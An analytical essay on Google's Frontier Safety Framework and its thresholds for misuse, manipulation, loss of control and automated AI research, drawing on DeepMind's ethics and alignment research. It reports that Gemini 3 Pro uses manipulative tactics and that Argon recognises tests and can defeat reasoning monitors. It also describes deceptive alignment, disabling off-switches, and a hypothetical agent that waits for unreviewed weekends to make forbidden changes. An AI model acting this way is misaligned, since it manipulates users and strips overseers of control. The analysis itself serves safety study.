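Google's safety report on Argon assesses the model against the thresholds. It also examines how completely the safeguards apply to cyber and CBRN misuse and how well they withstand jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The CBRN assessment includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. A model that recognises a test may hold back and so look less dangerous than it is. thezvi notes that Argon recognises tests much more often than its predecessors did, and that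 the evidence on how much this affects the results is mixed. This is another reason for caution about any finding that a model is below a threshold.

### Fraud, disinformation and surveillance

The other malicious uses identified in 2021 depend much less on rare expertise. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out that sending scam emails was already cheap, so they expected language models to help scammers in other ways. In most scams, a human took over once a victim replied. A model could keep the conversation going for several rounds, identify the most gullible people, and leave only those to the scammer. It could also imitate someone's writing style by learning from their old messages.

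They expected disinformation to change in a similar way, from a few false stories that spread widely to personalised conversations. They were less sure that this would be cost-effective. Some researchers thought that hiring people to write false content would remain cheaper, and nobody knew whether propagandists had enough reason to invest in the technology.

Labour was once the main obstacle to mass surveillance, because reading a whole population's messages required millions of analysts. A language model can learn from a few examples to pick out a particular kind of text, such as criticism of the government, and then search for it at scale. People who expect such monitoring may censor themselves, so the harm extends beyond the people the authorities identify. Censorship can also shape later AI systems, because text that a government removes from the web is missing from their training data.

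A threshold for surveillance would be difficult to define in the way the Framework requires. Models could already classify text very accurately in 2021, and social networks used them to find hate speech. Removing political dissent takes much the same capability. Whether the removal is legitimate depends on who does it and for what purpose, and evaluators cannot determine that by testing the model.

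The manipulation threshold covers fraud and disinformation only if they work through conversation with a model and cause severe harm, so it excludes ordinary scams and fake videos.

### What misuse looked like in practice

Such cases turned out to be common. In *Generative AI Misuse* (June 2024), Nahema Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere in Google collected about 200 incidents that the media reported between January 2023 and March 2024. They classified each by the tactic people used and, where possible, by their goal. Gabriel and William Isaac, who had worked on the 2021 taxonomy, also co-wrote this paper.

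Marchal and colleagues distinguished between exploiting what an AI system can do and attacking the system itself, for example with a jailbreak. About nine in ten incidents involved exploitation. Most needed little technical skill and used tools that were easy to obtain. The most frequent tactics involved imitating real people or fabricating evidence. Influencing public opinion was the most common goal, at about 27% of cases, ahead of both making money from products or services and committing scams and fraud.

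In early 2024, a single fraud cost a company about HK$200 million (roughly US$26 million). An employee in Hong Kong transferred the money after a video meeting in which the other participants, including the company's chief financial officer, were AI-generated imitations. The fraud relied on AI's ability to produce a convincing likeness, a capability the Framework does not include.

The next table compares these common forms of misuse, and the others on the 2021 list, with the Framework and the December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy.

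| Form of misuse | Framework 3.1 | Prohibited Use Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | Critical and tracked levels | Banned as help with illegal activity or terrorism |
| Malware and cyberattacks | Critical level for severe harm | Banned, including phishing |
| Influencing public opinion by deception | Only manipulation through conversation, if severe | Bans deceptive claims about government and democratic processes |
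| Scams and fraud | Only manipulation through conversation, if severe | Banned |
| Imitating a real person | No threshold | Banned if undisclosed and meant to deceive |
| Surveillance | No threshold | Bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent |
| Censorship | No threshold | No specific rule |

The incidents are not a representative sample of misuse. Journalists are more likely to notice a fake video of a politician than a private scam message, which may not be recognizable as AI-written. Someone who asks a chatbot about biological weapons and gives up will rarely appear in the news. The study is good evidence that people misuse AI in simple and familiar ways, but poor evidence about the probability of a catastrophic attack, which could be very unlikely in any given year and still worth preventing.

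Marchal and colleagues also found uses that were not clearly malicious and did not obviously break a provider's terms, such as political campaigns that used AI-generated material without clearly disclosing it. Usage policies can do little about these uses unless providers are willing to ban practices that many customers consider normal marketing.

### Usage policies and the 2025 AI Principles

The Prohibited Use Policy applies regardless of how capable a model is or how many people a misuse affects, so it prohibits a fifty-dollar scam as clearly as one that steals millions. In this respect, it covers the malicious uses listed in 2021 much better than the Framework does. It allows exceptions for educational, scientific, artistic and similar purposes, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm.

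The rules are hard to enforce. Google can close an account when it detects fraud, but a scammer's single request for a friendly letter may look harmless. The rules also apply only to users, so they don't limit what Google builds or sells. The company's AI Principles cover those decisions.

Google first published the Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a US military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The Principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

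On 4 February 2025, the date of version 2.0 of the Framework, Google replaced the Principles with a text that has no such list. In the new version, Google promises human oversight, due diligence, and alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, wrote in the accompanying post that competition for AI leadership was growing and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to develop AI that, among other things, supports national security.

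The revision replaced categorical exclusions with case-by-case judgment. It did not commit Google to building weapons or surveillance systems, or make every such project acceptable. Under the 2018 text, an outsider could object that a project was a weapon and therefore excluded. Now the objection has to be that Google's oversight is inadequate or that the project conflicts with international law or human rights, which is harder to establish from outside.

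As a result, surveillance and code for autonomous weapon systems, two concerns from the 2021 taxonomy, lost protection. Both fall outside the Framework's domains, so they depend on Google's other practices. Those practices follow the AI Principles, which no longer contain a specific commitment on either subject. Google's published commitments on these two concerns weakened while its rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks became more detailed.

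### Rare catastrophes and frequent misuse

Google's priorities are easiest to defend for biological weapons. Banks and police see many scams and can adapt to them, but a society may have no chance to learn from an attack that kills a very large number of people. A developer's safeguards also matter more when few models have the dangerous capability. If Gemini refuses to help a scammer, the scammer can write a scam letter with a much weaker model or without one, while someone who needs expert help with a weapon may have no good alternative.

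Multiplying probability by harm supports this priority, but the result is only as reliable as the probability estimate. Suppose a model creates a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year. If the true chance is one in a million, the toll falls to 0.1, and if it is one in a thousand, it rises to 100. Experts could reasonably disagree by that much about an unprecedented event. People are already losing money to fraud, so assessing its harm doesn't require such an estimate.

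Supporters of stricter rules on frequent misuse can also argue that small harms add up. Millions of convincing scams may cost more than one large cyberattack, and a steady supply of fabricated evidence can make people doubt real evidence.

There is a good case for reserving the strictest release conditions for rare catastrophes. Google can't recall a model's weights once they are public, but it can improve fraud detection after release as it learns how people misuse the product. This justifies addressing fraud later, but not scrutinizing it less. The Framework requires Google to assess a new frontier model for severe misuse before release. The Prohibited Use Policy doesn't require Google to measure how often people use Gemini for fraud or disinformation, or how often Google stops them.

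The two aims also conflict less than participants in the debate suggest, because better account monitoring and misuse detection may help against both scammers and would-be attackers. Surveillance by a paying government customer is different, because the developer may know about the use and approve of it. Stronger safeguards against users would not prevent such surveillance, and in 2025 Google removed the promise that had directly addressed it.

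## Manipulation and misplaced trust

In 2025, Google dropped a published safeguard against surveillance and added one against manipulation. Of the concerns raised in 2021, manipulation moved most clearly from ethics research into Google's release rules. Weidinger and colleagues had worried about criminals using a model to deceive a chosen victim, and about chatbots nudging their own users or exploiting their trust.

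The research behind the new rule dates from April 2024, the same month as the report on assistants. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, defined manipulation by AI systems and listed its mechanisms. Google later based its analysis of manipulation risk on their paper, and Flynn and colleagues said the threshold in version 3.0 put such research into practice. The ethics researchers also helped design the tests, and Laura Weidinger is listed last on the main study that measures manipulation by a Gemini model.

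### Kinds of influence

Much influence is harmless or welcome, so a rule against manipulation needs a way to distinguish it from ordinary persuasion. The table applies the distinctions made by Gabriel and colleagues and by El-Sayed and colleagues to an assistant that gets its user to exercise more.

| Kind of influence | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Gives relevant facts and sound reasons | The assistant explains that exercise is good for the heart |
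| Manipulation | Exploits biases or emotions, or misrepresents information, in a way that weakens a person's judgment | It shames the user about their body |
| Deception | Creates a false belief | It invents a worrying test result |
| Nudging | Changes how a person's options are arranged | It makes a morning workout the default in the user's calendar |
| Coercion | Uses threats or irresistible pressure | It threatens to delete the user's files |
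| Exploitation | Takes unfair advantage of a person's circumstances | It sells an overpriced training plan to someone frightened by a diagnosis |

The heart example comes from Gabriel and colleagues. The shaming comes from El-Sayed and colleagues, who describe a human fitness coach mixing shaming with sound health advice. The other examples are hypothetical.

El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Gabriel and colleagues note that some philosophers instead treat manipulation as a kind of deception. Shaming is a problem for that view because it can manipulate someone without creating a false belief.

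El-Sayed and colleagues define an AI system's output as manipulative if it is likely to change what people believe, prefer or do by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and to weaken their ability to decide for themselves. The definition doesn't require intent, so it can apply to an ordinary product as well as to a criminal's tool.

They also separate process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always involves process harm because it bypasses or overrides a person's judgment, even if the person ends up better off. Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the changed belief or behaviour. Honest persuasion can also cause outcome harm. For example, an assistant may use good reasons to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person may later develop an eating disorder.

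El-Sayed and colleagues concentrated on process harm rather than outcomes for three reasons. First, outcomes depend heavily on context. Counting calories, for example, may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Second, companies already had content policies against the clearest bad outcomes, such as self-harm. Third, El-Sayed and colleagues expected that less manipulation would mean fewer bad outcomes, because people who can think clearly tend to make better choices for themselves.

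They grouped the mechanisms of persuasion into six families: trust and rapport, anthropomorphism, personalisation, deception, manipulative strategies such as fearmongering, and changes to the choice environment such as defaults. Trust and anthropomorphism are closest to the 2021 worry about chatbots. A chatbot can build rapport by flattering its users, agreeing with them, or talking as if it had a relationship with them. It can seem human because it has a name, uses "I" or simulates emotion.

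El-Sayed and colleagues see some inherent risk of deception in a chatbot's friendliness, even if it gives honest reasons, because in their view AI systems have no feelings behind the friendliness. They cite research suggesting that human-like appeals work especially well on people looking for social connection.

### The harmful manipulation threshold

Version 3.0 of the Framework introduced the threshold in September 2025, and version 3.1 keeps the wording. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behaviour by interacting with them in high-stakes contexts that Google has identified, and if this would result in additional expected harm at severe scale. Google does not define "systematically" or "substantially", but the words presumably exclude a model that sways a few people by luck, or many people only slightly.

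Google took its analysis of manipulation from a paper by El-Sayed and colleagues about process harm, but built its threshold on outcomes. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google explains that the Framework concentrates on outcome harms because it deals with capabilities. A model could use fear and guilt in every conversation and stay below the threshold if people ignored these tactics.

Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and says it may substantially change both the threshold and its assessment. There is little history to learn from, and for Gemini 3 Pro, Google chose the domains to study by asking its own experts which risks seemed "least remote". Even though the threshold is exploratory, a model that reaches it must still meet the usual conditions for release.

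Google recommends Security Level 2+ for the model's weights, the same level as for the other misuse thresholds. It argues against measures that would greatly hinder innovation because the harm would develop comparatively slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse.

Suppose criminals stole a highly manipulative model and ran it as a free investment adviser that steered savers into a worthless fund. Banks might notice the transfers, and regulators could warn the public before most savers lost their money. A stolen model that helped someone build a biological weapon might allow no such response, so treating the two risks differently is reasonable.

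The argument is weaker for harms that nobody tracks, such as a gradual change in political views, which leaves no bank record. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long conversations allow persuasion in small and sometimes unnoticeable steps, and that no human reviews most of what chatbots write. Google does not name the social defences it means.

### The March 2026 study

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments testing Gemini 3 Pro in public policy, finance and health. The 10,101 participants lived in the UK (3,590), the US (3,749) and India (2,762).

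Participants first rated their position on an issue, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition, on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read flip cards with one-sided arguments. The others chatted for at least five exchanges with the model, which the researchers had secretly given a side to argue for. In about half of these chats, the model's instructions told it to use manipulative tactics. In the rest, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.

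Participants then gave their position again. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if it had started neutral or on the side the model or cards supported and moved at least half the remaining distance to that end of the scale. They counted a belief as flipped if it had started on the other side and crossed the midpoint.

The researchers also measured behaviour. Participants could agree to sign a petition or to consult a financial or health adviser, and could spend part of a small bonus on a donation, an investment or a trial of a food supplement. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

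The results are odds ratios comparing the chatbot with the flip cards. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. In finance, 316 participants strengthened their belief after talking to the model given manipulative instructions and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. With flip cards, 99 did and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. The ratio of the unrounded odds is 4.76. Overall, 49% strengthened their belief after the chat and 17% after the cards.

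A ratio of 1 means that the chatbot and the cards did equally well. "Unclear" marks results whose 95% confidence interval includes 1.

| Subject | Outcome | Goal and manipulative tactics | Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Strengthened belief | 1.46 | 1.39 |
| Public policy | Flipped belief | 2.10 | 1.83 |
| Public policy | Agreed to sign a petition | 1.34 | 1.25 |
| Public policy | Donated | 1.25 (unclear) | 1.25 (unclear) |
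| Finance | Strengthened belief | 4.76 | 3.53 |
| Finance | Flipped belief | 3.44 | 3.05 |
| Finance | Asked for an adviser | 1.20 (unclear) | 1.16 (unclear) |
| Finance | Invested the bonus | 1.52 | 1.38 |
| Health | Strengthened belief | 1.04 (unclear) | 0.73 |
| Health | Flipped belief | 1.42 | 0.79 (unclear) |
| Health | Asked for an adviser | 1.07 (unclear) | 1.05 (unclear) |
| Health | Paid for a supplement trial | 1.16 (unclear) | 1.02 (unclear) |

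The model changed beliefs more than behaviour, and it was most effective in finance. In health, the model given only a goal strengthened beliefs less often than the cards did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards on health topics may have made it stiff and repetitive. The health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, also worked unusually well, so some of the difference between topics may come from the cards.

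These figures measure persuasion in general, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call the measure "persuasive efficacy". The cards were static, whereas a conversation can help people understand an unfamiliar investment without manipulating them. Comparing the two groups that used the chatbot is a better test of the tactics. The difference between them was statistically significant for only three of the 12 outcomes: strengthened belief in finance, and both belief measures in health. Much of the effect seems to come from talking to a chatbot that argues for one side, whether or not it is told to manipulate people.

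### Attempting and succeeding

Akbulut and colleagues counted attempts at manipulation separately from successes. Another AI model checked every reply in the public policy chats for eight tactics, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they gave only a goal and didn't call for these tactics.

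The model was not clearly more successful when it attempted manipulation more often. In public policy, instructing it to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative tactics, but the two groups did not differ significantly on any outcome. Participants who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the model's position, while those who encountered attacks on an out-group, or doubts about sources such as the news media, were more likely to. These are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for multiple comparisons. The model may also have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

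This weakens one reason El-Sayed and colleagues gave for concentrating on process. If tactics reliably predicted outcomes, a developer could estimate the danger by reading transcripts, without recruiting thousands of people. The study suggests that the developer has to measure both tactics and outcomes. Even a failed attempt is still harmful on El-Sayed and colleagues' account, because trying to bypass someone's judgment wrongs that person.

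Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed that the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective perspective. It had argued for one side in every case, but the average rating was between 3.5 and 3.7 in both public policy groups and about 3.5 in both finance groups. The average fell below the midpoint of 3 only in health. On average, then, people in the policy and finance groups leaned towards thinking a secretly partisan chatbot was fair. This is a problem for Google's argument about social defences, because those defences depend on somebody noticing the manipulation.

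The results also differed by country. Indian participants were more likely than British and American ones to take action or commit money on health and public policy, although their beliefs strengthened less. A test limited to British participants, or to stated beliefs, could therefore miss effects in other countries or on behavior.

King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, calls the method the first empirically validated toolkit for measuring this kind of manipulation, and Google DeepMind released the materials so that others can run the same studies. King cautions that behaviour in a controlled experiment does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The researchers could not ethically cause serious harm, so participants risked a few dollars at most. The researchers did not study voice, highly personalised persuasion of vulnerable people, or effects on whole groups.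 They also did not study mental health, companionship or romance, where users may trust a chatbot far more than a paid participant does after a few exchanges.

### Results for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro against the threshold in November 2025, using a smaller version of the experiment with 610 participants in the UK. The model changed beliefs and behaviour significantly more than flip cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not close to the alert threshold, let alone the critical level.

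The later study makes this evidence look narrow. The 2025 test measured behaviour through petitions and donations in a single country, and Akbulut and colleagues later showed that results from one subject or country do not carry over well to another. They found much larger effects in finance, but this does not show that Gemini 3 Pro had reached the critical level, because shifting an imaginary portfolio is far less serious than the severe harm that level describes. No ethical experiment could demonstrate severe harm directly, so Google has to judge how far a result with small stakes applies to large ones.

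Google also counted attempts at manipulation. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even in simulated conversations where its only instruction was to help the user reach a decision. A chatbot manipulating someone who came for help is close to what Weidinger and colleagues worried about in 2021. Google said it would keep monitoring the behaviour and look into further mitigations. The increase counted little towards the threshold because Google relies mainly on success rates to assess it, and it found no evidence that the extra tactics worked.

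In the summary that thezvi quotes, Google names the thresholds that Gemini 4 Argon might be approaching, and manipulation is not one of them. This suggests that Google was less concerned about manipulation than about cyberattacks or biological risks. Google's safety report on Argon has about 15 pages on manipulation, but its chapter on safeguards against misuse has no section on it.

Whether a model will manipulate people on request is separate from how well it does so. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, follows up on a test that FAR.AI released in August 2025. The test checks whether models will argue for positions that range from the superiority of cake over pie to joining a terrorist group. Leading models refused almost every direct request for help with a crime, but many readily agreed to persuade someone else to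 commit one. In the follow-up, GPT and Claude models had improved, while Gemini had become worse.

Outside testers working with Google had found a low rate of overtly harmful replies when they gave Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy. Different prompts and model versions may explain why this result was more reassuring. King writes that DeepMind tests manipulation on subjects such as terrorism separately from its study, so a poor result on those subjects is mainly a problem for its content safeguards.

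### Ordinary products, companionship and overreliance

The threshold covers only part of the 2021 concern because it applies only to severe harm from misuse. For example, a chatbot could make a lonely user dependent on it without any misuse or severe harm.

El-Sayed and colleagues mention press reports about a Belgian man who died by suicide after a six-week conversation with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him. Nobody appears to have been using the chatbot to harm him. The reports date from 2023, so the system was weak by current standards. As with biased hiring, a capability threshold works poorly for such cases because people can become attached to a fairly simple program.

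The 2026 study narrowed the subject further by measuring only eight tactics. These exclude flattery, sycophancy, simulated affection and false identity, all of which El-Sayed and colleagues had listed as features that can contribute to persuasion. The eight were chosen after consulting outside experts, who considered them the most important threats to people's ability to deliberate. Akbulut and colleagues also treat nudging as related to manipulation but distinct from it. The 2021 entry included nudging, so a chatbot that steered people through defaults could score well on this test and still do what Weidinger and colleagues had warned about.

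Research on human-like chatbots continued outside the Framework. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, including Weidinger, used simulated users to measure 14 behaviours that make a chatbot seem human. They then confirmed with 1,101 people that these behaviours predicted how human-like real users found a chatbot. The models they tested behaved similarly, often expressing empathy and validating what the user said. Most of the behaviours first appeared only after several exchanges, so a test based on single answers would have missed them. Google adopted the simulated-conversation method to count manipulative tactics in Gemini 3 Pro, but the Framework still has no threshold for anthropomorphism.

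Iason Gabriel, Hannah Rose Kirk and others argued in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) that a chatbot can change its user's preferences over time. A companion that always does what its user wants may therefore satisfy wishes it helped create. The user may enjoy every conversation and still lose touch with friends. A test that compares opinions before and after one chat would not detect these long-term effects.

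In a longer study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it and less social. Participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have been a result of loneliness as well as a cause. A developer could still run a similar study on its own product and set a limit for dependence, as it does for child safety.

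Google now handles such concerns mostly through ordinary product testing. According to thezvi, the Argon report records better responses on mental health, less sycophancy, and a drop of more than two thirds in hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). He is sceptical of the sycophancy result because he thinks Google chose its comparison models so that Argon would always come out ahead.

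Fewer hallucinations would not necessarily reduce overreliance, because people may check a more accurate model less often. To find out, Google would have to measure how often users notice the model's mistakes, as well as how often it makes them.

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The ban can apply to a company that designs its own product to manipulate users, which the Framework's definition of misuse leaves out. Akbulut and colleagues measured smaller effects than the Act requires, partly because minor harm to many individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society. If Google counted harm that way in the Framework, it would find it much harder to leave dependence on companion chatbots to product policy.

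## Loss of human control and automated AI research

Manipulation was on the ethics researchers' lists for years before a release rule covered it. Loss of human control instead came into the Framework from alignment research, to which the 2021 taxonomy referred its readers. AI that speeds up AI research is not among the 21 risks listed in 2021 or the 21 listed in 2023. The Framework now puts loss of control and accelerated AI research in the same domain.

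### How a language agent comes to do something unintended

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) argued that AI systems that act only by producing text might still do serious harm. A sufficiently intelligent language agent might, for example, manipulate the people guarding it into giving it control of machinery. Most earlier work on alignment had pictured a robot or similar system acting on a person's behalf, and systems that only talk had seemed unlikely to be seriously harmful.

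They admitted that the distinction was fuzzy, because anyone could connect a text system to other equipment. Coding agents have since made it fuzzier. Google's teams have seen Gemini 4 Carbon, the successor to Argon, spend days investigating and fixing bugs across large codebases, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026).

Kenton and colleagues trace the problem to a designer's mistake in specifying the task. They count everything the designer supplies as part of the specification, including the training environment, the training algorithm and the reward function, which scores the system's behaviour. The system learns from what the designer supplied, which may differ from what the designer intended. Companies make the same mistake when they reward staff for one thing while hoping for another.

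The mistake can be in the training data, the training process, or the requirements for situations unlike those in training. Suppose a shop trains a chatbot to handle complaints. If the training text contains insults, the chatbot may learn to insult customers. If the shop rewards it whenever a customer leaves satisfied, it may learn to promise refunds that the shop won't pay. If a customer writes about wanting to die, it may respond badly because the designers never considered such a conversation.

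A correct objective may not be enough either. Kenton and colleagues point out that a capable agent may adopt secondary objectives because they help with the main one. It might disable its off-switch or tamper with the channel people use to give it feedback. A trained model may also have its own objective that fits the designer's during training but diverges from it later. They use the term "deceptive alignment" for cases where such a model behaves as the designer wants only because this serves its own objective.

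The behaviours they list are harmful content, deceptive language, manipulative language, and gaming. Gaming means exploiting a loophole in the objective, as the chatbot does with its false refunds. They thought the problem might become harder as agents improved, because an agent that finds loopholes faster leaves people less time to intervene. They also saw no reliable way to establish what a system is trying to do, since nobody could define this mathematically and the system's own answer might not be trustworthy.

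### The division of subjects in 2021

Kenton and colleagues listed several problems that they considered complementary to their subject but would not cover. These included malicious use, undue trust in a system that talks like a person, uneven performance across languages and dialects, unequal distribution of benefits, and job losses from automation. All of them appeared in the taxonomy nine months later.

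Each paper left out much of what the other covered. This was probably deliberate, because the two papers had four authors in common and the alignment paper came out while work on the taxonomy was under way. Both papers cover harmful content and manipulation, but they explain them differently. The taxonomy classifies toxic language as a harm to the people it insults. In the alignment paper, Kenton and colleagues asked why a system produces such language when its designer wanted something else.

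The 2023 area of human autonomy and integrity came closer to the Framework's later concern with whether people can still control the model, because its definition mentioned human control. But its four risks were about people's control over their own lives and work.

An assistant could do exactly what Google wants and still make a student so dependent on it that the student stops thinking independently. That would be a loss of autonomy in the 2023 sense, but it would have no bearing on the Framework's thresholds for misalignment. A coding agent that hid its changes from Google's reviewers would be relevant to those thresholds but would not reduce any user's autonomy, at least at first. The 2023 area is therefore only a partial precursor to the Framework, since it used the language of control earlier but for a mostly different problem.

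### Autonomy, deceptive alignment and misalignment

The autonomy threshold in version 1.0 treated a self-copying model as something people might misuse. Version 2.0 dropped that threshold and addressed deceptive alignment, defined as the risk that AI systems "purposefully undermine human control". This is broader than the term's meaning in *Alignment of Language Agents*, because it doesn't require the system to have pretended to share its designer's objective during training. Google DeepMind took no position on how likely the risk was and presented its rules as preparation for it.

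There were two levels. A model reached the first if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, developers could not rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. It reached the second if developers could not rule this out even when they monitored its outputs, including its written reasoning. Google DeepMind believed that automated monitoring of the reasoning was "an effective mitigation" at the first level, but it was still looking for a mitigation for the second.

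Google kept both levels in version 3.0 under the heading of misalignment, but only as illustrations, and it now described monitoring as "one possible mitigation". Google had become more cautious about committing itself to rules, even though the subject was more prominent in research by then and the AGI safety paper had been out for five months.

In version 3.1, the first level became the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, and Google removed the second. Google now relies on its machine learning R&D thresholds to mark when misalignment, misuse and structural risks "may reach a severe scale".

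In version 3.0, Google had suggested one reason for linking the subjects, writing that the ability to accelerate AI research may indicate a heightened ability to undermine human control. This is plausible because both require long chains of reasoning and skill with software, but they could develop at different speeds. A model that could evade its monitors without substantially accelerating AI research would reach only the tracked level, and Google would not have to write a safety case for it.

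In version 3.0, Google moved automated research out of the misuse section and gave two reasons for concern besides the link to loss of control. Models that can automate research may encourage developers to deploy AI more widely and at higher risk, and outsiders could misuse these models to obtain other powerful ones. Only misuse by outsiders requires a malicious person, so the misuse heading no longer fitted.

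### The Stealth and Situational Awareness level

A model reaches this TCL when its reasoning lets it use details of its deployment (situational awareness) and get around basic oversight (stealth) so well that, without additional mitigations, Google cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control".

For example, suppose a coding agent learns from a shared calendar that nobody reviews changes at weekends, so it waits until Saturday to make a forbidden change. It needs situational awareness to learn about this gap and see its relevance, and stealth to hold the change back until then. One such change might do little damage, so the agent would reach the threshold only if it could exploit gaps like this well enough to threaten people's control of important systems. Because the threshold describes an ability, the agent could reach it without ever having done so.

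This partly avoids the difficulty that Kenton and colleagues had with intent, because Google can decide that a model has reached the TCL without establishing what the model is trying to do. The same difficulty arises later, when Google assesses the remaining risk by considering the model's capabilities, its tendencies and the strength of the defences. Google repeats this assessment periodically and includes high-risk internal uses, such as building its own security systems.

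Google can accept the risk if it judges either that the mitigations are good enough or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed for significant harm. The misuse thresholds don't include the second option, because a criminal could still use a well-behaved model to cause harm. The option makes sense for misalignment, but it relies heavily on tests of how a model tends to behave. A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested, and Gemini 4 Argon's tendency to recognise tests makes this a practical concern.

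### Acceleration and full automation

A model reaches the acceleration level, the first CCL for machine learning R&D, when people have used it to develop AI and this has made progress substantially faster than historical rates. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind gave the example of progress at twice the 2020 to 2024 rate.

Version 3.0 dropped the doubling and the reference period. Version 2.0 also covered a model that "can or has been used" to produce the acceleration, while the later wording covers only one that has been used this way. Most CCLs describe what a model could do, but this one describes an effect that has already occurred, so Google has to rely on its alert threshold for advance warning. The baseline is now vaguer too, and AI already contributes to AI development. If "historical rates" come to include recent years, progress could speed up gradually without ever looking like a substantial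 departure from the past.

The second CCL, the automation level, describes a model that can fully automate the work of any team at Google that is trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. To replace a team that works on how well Gemini handles long documents, for example, the model would have to choose ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. It would not reach the level if it wrote all the code but people still chose the ideas, or if it did everything at a hundred times the team's budget. "Any team" presumably means every such team, so a model that could replace only this one would not qualify.

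A laboratory could reach either level without reaching the other. Researchers with very good AI tools might work twice as fast while still making every decision themselves. A model that replaces a team at the same cost and speed does not speed up research until the laboratory runs more copies.

Google recommends Security Level 3 for models that reach the acceleration level and Security Level 4 for those that reach the automation level, compared with 2+ for the misuse thresholds. Someone who stole a model that could automate AI research might soon develop far more powerful models, which Google says could be catastrophic without an effective defence. It recommends a lower security level for acceleration partly because it expects the speed-up to come from whole systems of models and working practices, so someone who stole only the weights would have only part of what they needed.

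Google also assesses these levels differently. With weapons, it must assume that somebody else may try harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous ability. It doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own rate of progress as evidence. That is reasonable, and probably more informative than a set of test exercises, but it makes some of the best evidence internal company data, which outsiders can see only if Google publishes it.

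### Gemini 4 Argon and its successor

In the executive summary that thezvi quotes, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without mitigations, was approaching the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. Both the statement and the threshold are cautious, since the TCL marks the point where Google can no longer rule out a loss of control. The finding does not mean that Argon tried to escape oversight or would have succeeded. But it weakens the argument that Argon is safe because it is incapable of escaping oversight, and leaves Google more dependent on its safeguards and on Argon's good behaviour. The company built a platform to monitor agents and respond to incidents.

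According to thezvi, Argon's written reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often defeat monitoring of that reasoning when it has an incentive to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. This recalls the discarded second level from version 3.0. The drop in performance is somewhat reassuring, because the tasks on which evasion would be most dangerous may also be hard. He did not think Argon was dangerous enough to justify major alarm.

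Google said Argon might be approaching some thresholds, but neither research CCL was among them. Google still added assessments of how far AI had automated research within Google DeepMind, the overall risk of losing control, and the model's alignment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that AI R&D had not significantly accelerated from end to end, and that AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved.

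Those findings are more compatible than they may seem. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. The coding now takes four days and the whole project takes 64, so the project goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 60 days would remain. A laboratory can therefore automate a large part of its work and still see only a modest increase in its overall pace. But once AI takes over the slow remaining steps, the overall pace could rise quickly, which is a good reason to track the components separately.

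The alignment assessment covers specification gaming, cheating and overreach, which includes continuing with a task that the model cannot complete. Kenton and colleagues described specification gaming in 2021. The Framework has no separate threshold for it, but Google now reports on it when it releases a model.

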